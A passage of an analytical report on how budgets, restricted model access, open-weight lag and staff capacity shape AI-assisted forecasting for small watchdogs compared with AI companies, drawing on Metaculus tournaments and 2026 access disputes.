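This controlled comparison is much stronger evidence than the surveys. But all eight pairs answered the same questions, so if those questions happened to favor long reasoning, all eight results would be skewed the same way. Metaculus also didn't publish what each version cost, so the test can't show how many points an extra dollar buys.

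A small organisation has good reason to make sure its forecaster can search the web, but little reason to pay extra for a particular search company. In a live test of Bridgewater's system, removing search made the Brier score 3.6 times worse, according to Metaculus. Eleven of Metaculus's bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups. The best averaged 3.47 points and the next 3.23, and Metaculus attributed the differences to noise.

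Combining several bots helps up to a point. Metaculus recalculated the Spring results with teams of different sizes, adding bots in order of rank, so each new member was usually weaker than the last. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at around 50 bots. In the summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. These results show that adding poor forecasts can make a team less accurate, but not that running the same good bot more than ten times would do so.

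Even equally good forecasts bring smaller and smaller gains, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that each run has an error with a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two runs have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of k runs then has a variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k.

With ρ = 0.6, the variance is 1 for one run, 0.8 for two, 0.7 for four, 0.64 for ten and 0.604 for a hundred. The second run reduces the variance more than the next 98 combined. More runs can't bring it below 0.6, because all runs share that part of the error. A buyer can lower ρ by using models that make different mistakes, which is why nostreambot includes xAI's Grok alongside its other models. Running four different models may be better value than running one model a hundred times.

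### A model of diminishing returns

A simple way to think about spending is the formula

score = a + b·log₁₀(spend),

where a is the score for $1 and b is the gain each time spending rises tenfold. Suppose a is 10 points and b is 3. A $1 forecast scores 10, a $10 forecast 13, a $100 forecast 16 and a $1,000 forecast 19. The first three extra points cost $9 and the last three cost $900. This is a model with invented numbers, and nobody should read it as a measured law of forecasting.

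The formula implies that cheaper computing power doesn't help a small organisation catch up with a richer rival in a contest. If one side spends R times as much as the other, it leads by b·log₁₀(R) points, however much the two spend in total. A rival with 100 times the budget leads by six points whether the budgets are $1 and $100 or $10 and $1,000. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper, both sides gain three points and the lead stays the same.

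For a threshold decision, the same formula is encouraging, because the poorer side will eventually be able to afford the forecast that the richer side has today. A side with a hundredth of the budget will be two years behind if computing power becomes ten times cheaper every year, and nearly three years behind if it becomes five times cheaper.

The formula must fail at some point, because it lets scores rise forever, and no forecaster can do better than giving every event its true probability. The averaging calculation above includes such a limit. If forecasting works the same way, a side that spends 100 times as much as the other will have little or no lead once both are near the limit.

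The surveys can't show which model is closer to the truth. Going from $0.50 to $1.40 per question is less than half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so with b at 3 it would raise the score by only 1.3 points. The average score of a leading bot in Spring 2026 was uncertain by about four points in either direction, so a real 1.3-point gain could easily go undetected. The tournaments also don't show what happens at $1,000 per question. Companies that sell forecasts to hedge funds and governments probably charge more than the public price of a few dollars, as Hindustan Times notes, but it is unknown whether their customers get better forecasts.

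### Paying for a year of forecasts

The price gap between AI and human forecasts is much larger than any gap between bots. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared his five-minute, $8 AI forecast with a human price of "tens of thousands of dollars", which became "thousands of dollars" in a later post. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. At $10,000, a human forecast costs 1,250 times as much as the AI one, and at $2,000, 250 times as much.

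FutureSearch offered Alexander access to its tool so that he could write about it, and he didn't hire a human team, so his test was not a full comparison of the two services. However, the price difference is so large that the exact price of a human team hardly matters.

Suppose a watchdog wants weekly forecasts on 500 questions about AI companies, laws and accidents. That makes 26,000 forecasts a year.

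| Price per forecast | Based on | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | Bottom half of the Fall 2025 winners | $13,000 |
| $1.40 | Top 15 winners | $36,400 |
| $8 | Alexander's test | $208,000 |
| $10,000 | Human superforecasters | $260 million |

No one would buy 26,000 human forecasts a year, so cheap AI forecasts make a new kind of monitoring possible. The more realistic choice is between AI forecasts at $36,400 a year and at $208,000, and many small charities could afford only the first. The gap partly reflects the difference between building and buying, since developers spent $1.40 per forecast to run bots they had built themselves, while $8 was the price per forecast of a finished product. The $8 forecast isn't necessarily more accurate.

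The watchdog could also spend more on some questions than on others. Spending $0.50 a week on each of 450 questions and $8 a week on each of the 50 most important ones would cost $32,500 a year, less than spending $1.40 a week on every question. Not every question needs a weekly update, and a cheap program could monitor the news and trigger a new forecast only when something has changed.

At these prices, staff time soon becomes the larger cost. Spending five minutes on each of the 500 answers would take about 42 hours a week, a full-time job.

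### Problems that reward a bigger budget

Forecasting may be an unusually good field for people with little money. Nobody can check a forecast until the event, so someone who makes a hundred forecasts of the same event can average them but can't pick out the best one. In mathematics and programming, people can often recognise a correct answer at once, for example by using a program that checks proofs, so someone with more money can keep paying for new attempts and discard the failures.

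If an AI has a 2% chance of solving a hard problem on each independent attempt, ten attempts have an 18% chance of producing a solution, and a hundred have an 87% chance. At $300 an attempt, the hundred would cost $30,000, which a rich laboratory could reasonably pay for a valuable result. A small laboratory might spend $3,000 on ten attempts and would most likely get nothing.

Epoch AI's runs on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős, had a budget of $300 per problem and cost more than $220,000 in total. Many organisations could pay for a single problem, but far fewer could pay for hundreds of attempts. Someone who doesn't know in advance which problems the AI can solve has to pay for the failures as well.

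Repeated attempts have limits in mathematics too, because a model that lacks an idea the proof needs may fail the hundredth time for the same reason as the first. Much policy research falls between forecasting and mathematics in how easily results can be checked. An AI that looks for security flaws in a model can often test whether it has found one, so extra attempts are useful. There is no such test for an assessment of a proposed law, so the reader must judge which of several drafts is best.

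A cautious actor, such as a watchdog that mainly wants probabilities, can get most of the available accuracy for a few dollars. A racing actor, such as an AI company that uses its models to write code or improve algorithms, can often check the results, so its larger budget may keep improving them.

### Cheaper tokens and more expensive tasks

Providers usually charge for models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Token prices have fallen quickly, but the price of a finished task also depends on how many tokens it uses:

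price of task = price per token × tokens per call × number of calls.

A forecast can become more expensive even as token prices fall. Suppose a simple forecaster makes one call of 2,000 tokens at $10 per million tokens, so its forecast costs two cents. A year later tokens cost a tenth as much, but a new forecaster makes 28 calls of 10,000 tokens each. Its forecast costs 28 cents, 14 times as much as before.

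Prices for a fixed level of performance give a fairer picture of progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming was falling by a factor of about five to ten a year. It also noted that much of the progress in top scores had come from using more expensive models. If the price of forecasting fell at the same rate, a forecast as accurate as today's $8 one would cost between $0.80 and $1.60 in a year, and the watchdog's bill would fall from $208,000 to between $20,800 and $41,600.

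A model's knowledge becomes outdated, so a user who keeps last year's model because it has become cheap will slowly lose forecasting accuracy. Metaculus cites a benchmark called Daily Oracle, on which performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as the models' training data aged. Letting the models look up recent articles reduced the loss but didn't remove it. A small organisation can use older models for a while, but it must keep replacing them, and the usual price trends leave out this cost.

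### Credits, discounts and prizes

AI companies help with some of these costs. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, which pay for a program's calls to a model. Anthropic had a similar scheme for outside research on AI safety and alignment. At $1.40 per forecast, a $1,000 credit would pay for 714 forecasts, which is plenty for a pilot project or for running a bot through a whole Metaculus season. It would cover only ten days of the watchdog's 500 questions a week.

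Discounts for non-profits often apply to subscriptions rather than API access. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced discounts of up to 75% for non-profits on team and enterprise subscriptions to Claude. Staff can use a subscription to ask questions and draft reports, but an automated system that makes thousands of calls usually needs API access, which the organisation pays for separately. Neither discounts nor credits pay for maintaining the system or for paywalled data. Credits also come from the companies that a watchdog may be investigating, and those companies can change the terms or end the scheme.

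Prize money is a less obvious subsidy. Metaculus offers bot developers $175,000 a year, and even a small share of a season's $50,000 can recover a running cost of a few hundred dollars. But the prizes are for accuracy on Metaculus's questions, so a charity that needs forecasts about a local election or an obscure regulation still has to pay for those itself. The charity benefits more from the code that several entrants have published and from the developers' advice on Metaculus, which includes a section on managing costs.

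## Models withheld from the public and how soon open ones catch up

Some of the strongest models are available only to approved customers for their first months. Anthropic and OpenAI released several of their newest models this way in 2026. The wait usually ended when the developer released a version to everyone, or when another developer published an open-weight model that was about as good. How much customers lose by being refused therefore depends on how long the wait lasts and how much forecasts improve in that time.

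### Who got which model in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it (Willison, 2026). It instead shared the model with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*). The model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws, and Anthropic wanted to give software maintainers a head start in fixing them. The company committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

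The UK's AI Security Institute tested the model too, and published its assessment the following week. Most of Europe had no access to the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had learned something about how the model worked from those talks, but couldn't try it.

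*OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (LaCasse) describes how OpenAI offered the Commission its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised the model to a group of approved users at the end of April. By the time of OpenAI's offer, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without getting Mythos. Anthropic may not have been free to agree, since *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds.

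At the start of June, the EU seemed about to gain access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join the programme. The two sides still had to settle the terms. One issue, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, was how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

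Anthropic then released its next model as Mythos 5 for vetted partners and as Fable 5, with more safeguards, for the public. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It objected that the technique had revealed only minor, already known flaws, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find.

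Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced that the company's newest models would start with a limited preview. OpenAI said the US government had requested this, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. The government approved each of the roughly 20 partners by name, according to The Next Web (2026). *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to about 100 American companies and federal agencies the same day. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, and the government later lifted its limits on GPT-5.6 as well.

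Companies still kept lists of approved partners in July, but CNBC's sources said they now needed government approval for these lists, while the White House called participation voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). ENISA was still waiting for access to Claude Mythos. On 1 July the Commission said that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

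| Model | First users outside the company | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 partners and the UK institute, April | About 150 more partners from June |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Approved users, from about May | OpenAI offered it to the European Commission in May |
| Fable 5 | The public, early June | Off for everyone from 12 June to 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted partners, early June | ENISA had it by 10 September |
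| GPT-5.6 | About 20 approved partners, 26 June | The US later lifted the limit |
| GPT-6 Astra | Customers, from 3 September | ENISA had it within about a week |

### Where access stood in late 2026

ENISA waited five months for a Mythos model and about a week for GPT-6 Astra. While it waited for Mythos, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission calling for access. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission hasn't said whether such pressure led to the agreement with Anthropic. The supplier's willingness seems to matter more than technical obstacles, since both companies had to provide the same agency with a powerful hacking tool.

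ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. An insider said the UK institute hadn't received 5.1 either, so early access to one model doesn't guarantee early access to the next. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which safeguards are active in the version ENISA is testing. If that version has more safeguards than the one American partners use, it may look less dangerous than theirs.

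ENISA has looked for other suppliers. In October, ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reported that the agency was testing how well models from the French company Mistral could find, fix and exploit security flaws. The European Commission also plans a secure platform for testing advanced models and hopes to have it ready by the end of 2026.

By November Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it is available to vetted security teams and life scientists, who can apply through two verification programmes. Neither programme clearly covers groups that want to forecast a law or study an AI company, but such groups can use the public Fable 5.2, which has the same underlying model.

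### Did the insiders get better forecasts?

The companies and the US government gave hacking and other security risks as their reasons for restricting these models, and Anthropic later added the misuse of biology. None of them cited forecasting ability, so any advantage the models offer in forecasting or strategy is an inference.

The inference has some basis. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and says its strength in cybersecurity comes from being better at coding and multi-step tasks. Lucilla Sioli, who heads the EU's AI Office, told the European Parliament that the jump in hacking ability was linked to significant gains in other areas. A model that can trace a flaw through a large program might also be better at tracking a bill's progress through a parliament.

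But there is no direct evidence for this. Anthropic's benchmark table for Mythos 5.2 covers coding, science, office work, robotics and protein design, but has no forecasting test. No forecasting score for any of the models appears to have become public while the developer was withholding the model. Newer models also aren't always better forecasters. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 tournament, the best bot with GPT-5.2 scored lower than its counterpart with the older GPT-5.1, although the difference could be due to chance. Among outside developers, using GPT-5.4 correlated at 0.42 with a bot's score, the highest of any feature in the spring survey, while using a Claude Opus model had a correlation of almost zero. Neither correlation is statistically significant after correction.

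If Mythos Preview was an excellent forecaster, the public still waited only about two months for something similar, because Fable 5 arrived in early June. ENISA waited five months for the hacking abilities that Fable blocks. Fable 5.2 performs differently from Mythos 5.2 only when its safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The safeguards should affect most forecasting questions just as little, though they could intervene when a user asks how a particular cyberattack might unfold.

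Getting permission to use Mythos Preview was a much bigger obstacle than its price. The model cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. A forecast that required it to read 250,000 tokens and write 30,000 would have cost $10 in April, compared with $3.20 at Mythos 5.2's prices. Many watchdogs could have paid for a few hundred forecasts in April if Anthropic had given them access.

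An organisation that investigates AI companies faces a confidentiality risk even if it gets permission to use their models. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, and it announced the same period for Fable 5. A watchdog that used these models to examine Anthropic would leave its questions on Anthropic's servers, including any that revealed what it suspected.

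### Models in use before their release

Developers' staff usually get a model before any partners do. OpenAI has said it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and it released the model in March 2023, so its employees could use it for about seven months before its release. The gap can be shorter. Anthropic's teams, the US government, the UK institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6.

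This testing protects the public, but the company can meanwhile use the model for other work. Its staff could ask it to forecast a rival's next release or the votes on a safety bill, and no outsider would have an equally capable tool to check the answer. No public record shows how often companies do this or whether it works.

EU rules cover some internal use of models. According to The Decoder, the EU's guidelines say that using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if the use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects people's rights there. It is unclear whether this would cover a company that used an unreleased model only to plan its own strategy. Whatever powers regulators have to inspect such a model, they would first need to know that it existed.

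A developer's own employees can also lose access to its models. The June directive applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so some of the people who helped build Fable 5 lost the right to use it.

### The case for restricting access

A tool that finds security flaws is equally useful for fixing and exploiting them, so it matters who gets it first. In *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues for differential access in cybersecurity. It proposes promoting access to low-risk tools, managing access to riskier ones and denying access to the most dangerous by default, while prioritizing defenders throughout.

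If defenders get a tool six months before attackers do and fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 74% of the flaws by the time attackers get it. If both sides got it on the same day, defenders would have fixed none by then. The benefit depends heavily on how quickly defenders fix flaws. At 5% a month, they would fix only 26% in the same six months.

Slow repairs may be a serious problem. By June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and the company said that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. This supports giving partners a head start, because repairs take time, but it also suggests that some partners could find flaws faster than anyone could fix them. The head start would be short, because Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within six to 12 months, perhaps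 without safeguards.

Restricting access also limits leaks. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic might have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of a leak and little bureaucracy. He thought the UK institute had a proven record, while the EU's AI Office was untested.

None of this is a strong argument for withholding forecasts. A hospital that gets a hacking tool early can repair its computers before criminals attack them, but making the public wait for a forecast of a safety law that an AI company already has doesn't make the public safer. A more sensible form of differential access in forecasting would give overseers the tool early, so that they could check a company's claims before a decision.

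### The case against

Overseers need a company's consent to examine a restricted model, even if they may have to oversee that company. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle the risks. Companies can also choose which overseers to favour, and the UK institute and the EU's agencies had very different experiences in April. An agency that needs a company to grant its next request might hesitate to publish a harsh assessment, though nothing suggests that this has happened.

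The US government, as well as the developer, can cut off most countries' access to an American model. Anthropic received the June directive at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day, giving foreign customers no notice and no chance to finish their work on the model. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes this as a reminder that much of the world depends on the US government for access to the best AI, and predicts that restrictions will become more aggressive if progress accelerates. A lawyer at the Indian firm Trilegal told Business Standard that companies should now treat access to models as a supply-chain risk and buy from several regions.

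The harm from a few months' delay is harder to establish. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already using less sophisticated models to find and repair flaws in their own systems. He didn't expect the lack of Mythos to be a disaster. If he is right, the EU lost some time and some knowledge of what attackers might soon be able to do, but could still protect itself.

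The case for restricting access is stronger for specific dangerous abilities than for general ones. Anthropic's two versions reflect this difference reasonably well, because everyone gets the general model and only vetted users get the hacking and biology tools. The directive suspended this compromise for 19 days by cutting off the public version too.

### How far behind open models are

Users who have downloaded an open-weight model can run it without an internet connection and keep it even if the developer stops offering it. According to Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*, the director of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has confirmed that the agency tests Chinese open-weight models, and it uses isolated networks to keep its data out of China's reach. A watchdog could likewise use a downloaded model to investigate an AI company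 without sending that company its questions.

At any given time, open models are less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about four months in 2026. This is an average for general ability, so the lag may be longer for a particular skill, and it may grow after an unusually large advance. Anthropic estimated that other companies would take longer, six to 12 months, to match Mythos Preview with either closed or open models.

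How much worse an open model is depends on both its lag in months and the speed of progress. A four-month lag matters much more when models improve every few weeks than when they are hardly improving. Winter-Levy and colleagues call the gap in ability between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and treat it separately from the speed of progress.

### Retraining open models to forecast

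Open weights also let users retrain a model, and several groups have done this for forecasting. They collect questions about events whose outcomes are known and give the model only information from before each event. The model makes a forecast, and the training program adjusts its parameters to make accurate forecasts more likely. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning, because the outcome is enough to score the forecast.

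The company Lightning Rod used this method to make Foresight-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. In a backtest on Metaculus questions that it hadn't seen in training, it had a Brier score of 0.179, where lower is better and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Qwen3-235B, an open model more than seven times as large, scored 0.211 with prompting alone. Foresight-32B has also come first in the sports section of Prophet Arena, a live test, but forecasting sports is very different from forecasting AI policy.

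Mantic, a forecasting startup, retrained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025, this raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. On the scale Mantic used, always answering 50% to yes-or-no questions earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100. For such questions, the improvement is equivalent to assigning the true outcome a probability of 69% instead of 65%. This result also came from a backtest. Mantic's bot came fourth in the Spring 2026 tournament, but it may not have used the retrained model.

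OpenForecaster, from a Max Planck team in Germany, is much smaller, with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had a language model write questions from news articles, so they got tens of thousands of training examples without waiting for new events. They report that it matches much larger commercial models on questions from May to August 2025, but this result also comes from a backtest.

| Model | Result | Type of test |
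|---|---|---|
| Foresight-32B | Brier score of 0.179, against 0.211 for a larger open model | Backtest |
| Foresight-32B | First place in sports on Prophet Arena | Live |
| Mantic's gpt-oss-120b | Score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 | Backtest |
| OpenForecaster 8B | Matched much larger models, according to its developers | Backtest |

If a model learned an outcome in training, telling it to ignore that outcome doesn't make a backtest valid. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when models were told to answer as if the outcome were unknown. Careful developers avoid this problem by choosing questions from after the model's training data ends, but articles from that period can still reveal the outcome. Metaculus concluded in its 2026 review that retraining could bring small open models close to the previous generation of closed ones, though none of the smaller models had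 matched the best closed models of its time.

Rich organisations can retrain open models too. In experiments, Mantic found that the best combination of four models consisted of its retrained gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The open model was useful because it made different mistakes from the others. Mantic hasn't used this combination in live forecasting, but the result suggests that a good open model can improve the forecasts of people who already have the best closed models.

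### What four months costs in accuracy

At Metaculus's estimate of 0.9 peer-score points a month for simple bots, a lag of m months costs about

0.9 × m points.

A four-month gap between models amounts to 3.6 points. If a forecaster with the newer model gave the true outcome of a yes-or-no question an 80% chance, one with the older model would give it about 77%. The best scaffolds added more than that, 5 to 11 points in Fall 2025.

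The next table compares several forecasters with a simple bot running on the newest public model. It assumes that a scaffold helps every model equally, and that an AI company can use its own model two months before release.

| Model | Without a scaffold | With a good scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Open model, four months behind | −3.6 | +1.4 to +7.4 |
| Newest public model | 0 | +5 to +11 |
| Unreleased model, two months ahead | +1.8 | +6.8 to +12.8 |

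A small group with an open model and a good scaffold should beat a richer rival that uses the newest model carelessly. If the rival also has a good scaffold, the small group is behind by 3.6 points, or by 5.4 if the rival uses an unreleased model. At 5.4 points, the 80% forecast corresponds to about 76%. A gap of that size will seldom change the decisions of an inspector who acts on any risk above 10%, but a trader making thousands of independent bets could steadily lose money.

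Metaculus's own bots all used the same prompt, so they provide a rough check. The bot using GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points, and the best bot using an open model, DeepSeek 3.2, averaged 7.2. The gap of 4.1 points is close to the predicted 3.6 and, at 0.9 points a month, amounts to a lag of about four and a half months.

The tournament results are compatible with Epoch's estimate of a four-month lag but can't confirm it, because the agreement may be luck. The 95% interval runs from 7.2 to 15.5 for GPT-5.1 and from 3.8 to 10.6 for DeepSeek. If their errors were independent, the gap could be anywhere from about −1 to 9 points. The estimated lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. DeepSeek 3.2 was 1.4 points behind GPT-5.2, released at about the same time, but it was also 1.2 points behind OpenAI's o3, which was more than seven months older. Read literally, the first comparison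 suggests a lag of less than two months and the second a lag of more than seven.

DeepSeek still came fifth among Metaculus's 65 bots, ahead of the standard versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An open model given plenty of reasoning did better than a newer closed model on its ordinary settings.

The assumption that scaffolds help all models equally is less certain. Metaculus has noticed that scaffolds help recent models much more than they helped earlier ones. If that continues, the newest model would have a larger advantage with a scaffold than without one, and 3.6 points would be too low an estimate of the gap for serious forecasters. Progress could also speed up. If models gained 1.8 points a month, a four-month lag would mean a gap of 7.2 points.

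### If China stops publishing its best models

Many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the short lag depends partly on the Chinese government's decisions. Reuters reported in summer 2026, according to Business Standard, that Chinese authorities had spent a month consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about limiting overseas access to their most advanced models. The discussions were about models the companies hadn't yet released. The authorities hadn't made a decision or set a timetable.

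China has a commercial reason to keep releasing open models. Free weights have made Alibaba's Qwen and Z.ai's GLM popular with developers worldwide, and China would lose some of that influence if it restricted them. But Washington had just shut off a commercial model worldwide, and Beijing may now see less reason to let Chinese companies share theirs.

A restriction would stop newer models from replacing the ones people have already downloaded, but it wouldn't remove those. If the best open model stayed the same while closed models kept improving at the recent rate, the lag would grow by a month every month, reaching 16 months after a year. The gap would grow from 3.6 points to 14.4, more than even the best scaffolds added. This is the worst case, because OpenAI, Mistral and others outside China also publish open weights. Their models might be further behind than China's best, but they would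 keep the gap from growing without limit.

Closed developers might also find ways to keep open models from catching up as quickly. Some open models have been trained on the outputs of stronger closed ones, a technique called distillation. Winter-Levy and colleagues describe a future in which the leading companies block distillation, protect their other methods and keep a large lead in computing power. Small organisations would then lose their cheap alternative just as the best models became harder to access.

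### What publicly funded computing adds

Running an open model requires computing hardware, which governments have begun to offer researchers. The UK's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol opened fully in 2025 with 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. In the United States, a pilot called the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource has given researchers computing time since 2024. Approved projects usually pay nothing.

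Forecasting needs very little computing. The watchdog with 500 weekly questions would use about 7.3 billion tokens a year if each question took 28 calls of 10,000 tokens. A chip processing 2,000 tokens a second would finish in 42 days, though this speed is an assumption and varies widely with the model and setup. At a rental price of $3 an hour, the year's computing would cost about $3,000. Many small organisations could pay this themselves, though they would still need to pay for searches, data and staff.

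Public computing power is more useful for work that needs many chips at once. A university team could retrain an open model on thousands of questions about AI policy, test it on new events and publish the weights, so that every watchdog could use the model without repeating the training. The team could also publish its failed experiments, which a startup has little reason to do. Campaign groups may not qualify for computing time on their own, but they could supply questions for a university to train on.

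Governments that want to replace the closed models have to spend much more. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power than retraining an existing one, and the national machines also have to serve climate scientists and medical researchers. A public computer can't run Mythos or any other closed model unless the developer agrees to put the weights on it.

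## Skill, staff and the ability to act on an answer

A charity with a good open model and enough computing time still has to turn its forecasts into decisions. An AI company can employ specialists to write the questions, check the answers and persuade whoever is in charge to act on them. In a small charity, one person may do all of this between other duties.

### One forecast in two organisations

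Suppose a legislature is considering a bill that would make AI companies report serious accidents. A charity with six staff supports the bill, a large AI company opposes it, and both use the same AI forecaster.

The charity asks whether the bill will pass and gets a forecast of 60%. But it mainly cares about the bill's duty to report accidents, which legislators could remove before the final vote. If the duty would survive in only 40% of the cases where the bill passes, it has a 24% chance of becoming law. The company's lawyers have read every draft, so they ask about the duty from the start. Both forecasts may be accurate, but the charity's could lead it to stop campaigning too early.

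The company can also give the forecaster better information. Its lobbyists have met most of the committee and recorded what each member said, while the charity's notes are in the mailbox of a volunteer who left last year. A regulator, by contrast, can have excellent information that it can't use. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025), a Forethought report on the US government, points out that agencies hold a lot of sensitive data under complicated and inconsistent rules, and that much of their data isn't digital.

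An organisation can judge a tool's answer more easily if it has asked many questions before. Suppose the tool tends to give a probability of 20% when the true chance is 40%. An organisation that has kept 200 such forecasts will expect about 40 of the events to happen, see about 80, and know that something is wrong. One that has kept ten will expect two, and has a one in six chance of seeing two or fewer despite the tool's large error.

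Someone then has to persuade the organisation's leaders to use the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten says this was awkward with human superforecasters, because few leaders had heard of them and the explanation usually began with a book recommendation. It predicts that AI forecasts will be easier to sell, since a well-known product can build a reputation and people already imagine machines thinking in exact percentages. Forethought argues that a tool that would benefit the whole organisation can still go unused unless a particular person will stake their reputation and part of a budget on it. A company can appoint that person, but the only person at the charity who understands the tool may have no budget.

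Finally, the organisation has to act in time. The forecaster produces an answer in minutes, but the charity's board meets every 30 days. If the charity has ten days to respond to an amendment and needs the board's approval, there is only a one-in-three chance that the board will meet before the deadline. The charity could fix this at no cost by letting its director decide.

Small losses at each step compound quickly. Suppose all five steps must go right, and each does so 80% of the time in the charity and 95% of the time in the company. If the steps are independent, the charity makes good use of 33% of its forecasts and the company of 77%. The inspection forecast that was worth $2,000 a site to a regulator would be worth about $655 at the charity's rate. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a better model may help a small organisation less than a better routine would.

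An organisation that completes every step can still make a poor decision with an accurate forecast. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a retail study in which AI support made forecasts more accurate and reduced waste but also lowered sales. The shops may have ordered only what they expected to sell, which would reduce waste but make them run out more often.

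### Two early experiments

AI might make up for some of these weaknesses, since it can also suggest a better question, criticise its own answer and draft the memo to the board. If it does, it should help the charity more than the company. The first experiments gave conflicting evidence on whether weaker users gain more.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from November 2023 in which 991 people forecast six numbers, such as how many refugees and migrants would reach Europe by sea in December. Two groups could consult GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the best models, without internet access. One group's assistant had instructions to reason like a superforecaster, and the other's had instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, much weaker model that would not make forecasts. Compared with the control group,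 people's errors were 24% smaller with the superforecasting assistant and 28% smaller with the overconfident one.

The bad assistant's success came largely from one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants may have confused this with the price of a bitcoin and given figures that were far too low. The bad assistant pushed people towards much higher numbers, which were closer to the truth by chance. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the data, but it is more plausible than the one that includes the Bitcoin question.

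The researchers had expected weaker forecasters to gain more from the AI. They found no difference, but the test could easily have missed one. They ranked people's skill using three short questions, one of which was whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would happen anywhere on Earth in the next few weeks. The people they classed as more skilled weren't significantly better at the main task. The margin of error was wide enough that the skilled group might have gained less than half as much as the others, or more than one and a half times as much. And since everyone had some kind of chatbot, the trial couldn't show whether AI help was better than none.

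Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) found in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* that results depended on the user. They randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to receive either a GPT-4 business adviser on WhatsApp or written business guides. The average effect of the AI on revenue and profit was too small to distinguish from zero. But according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the AI, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

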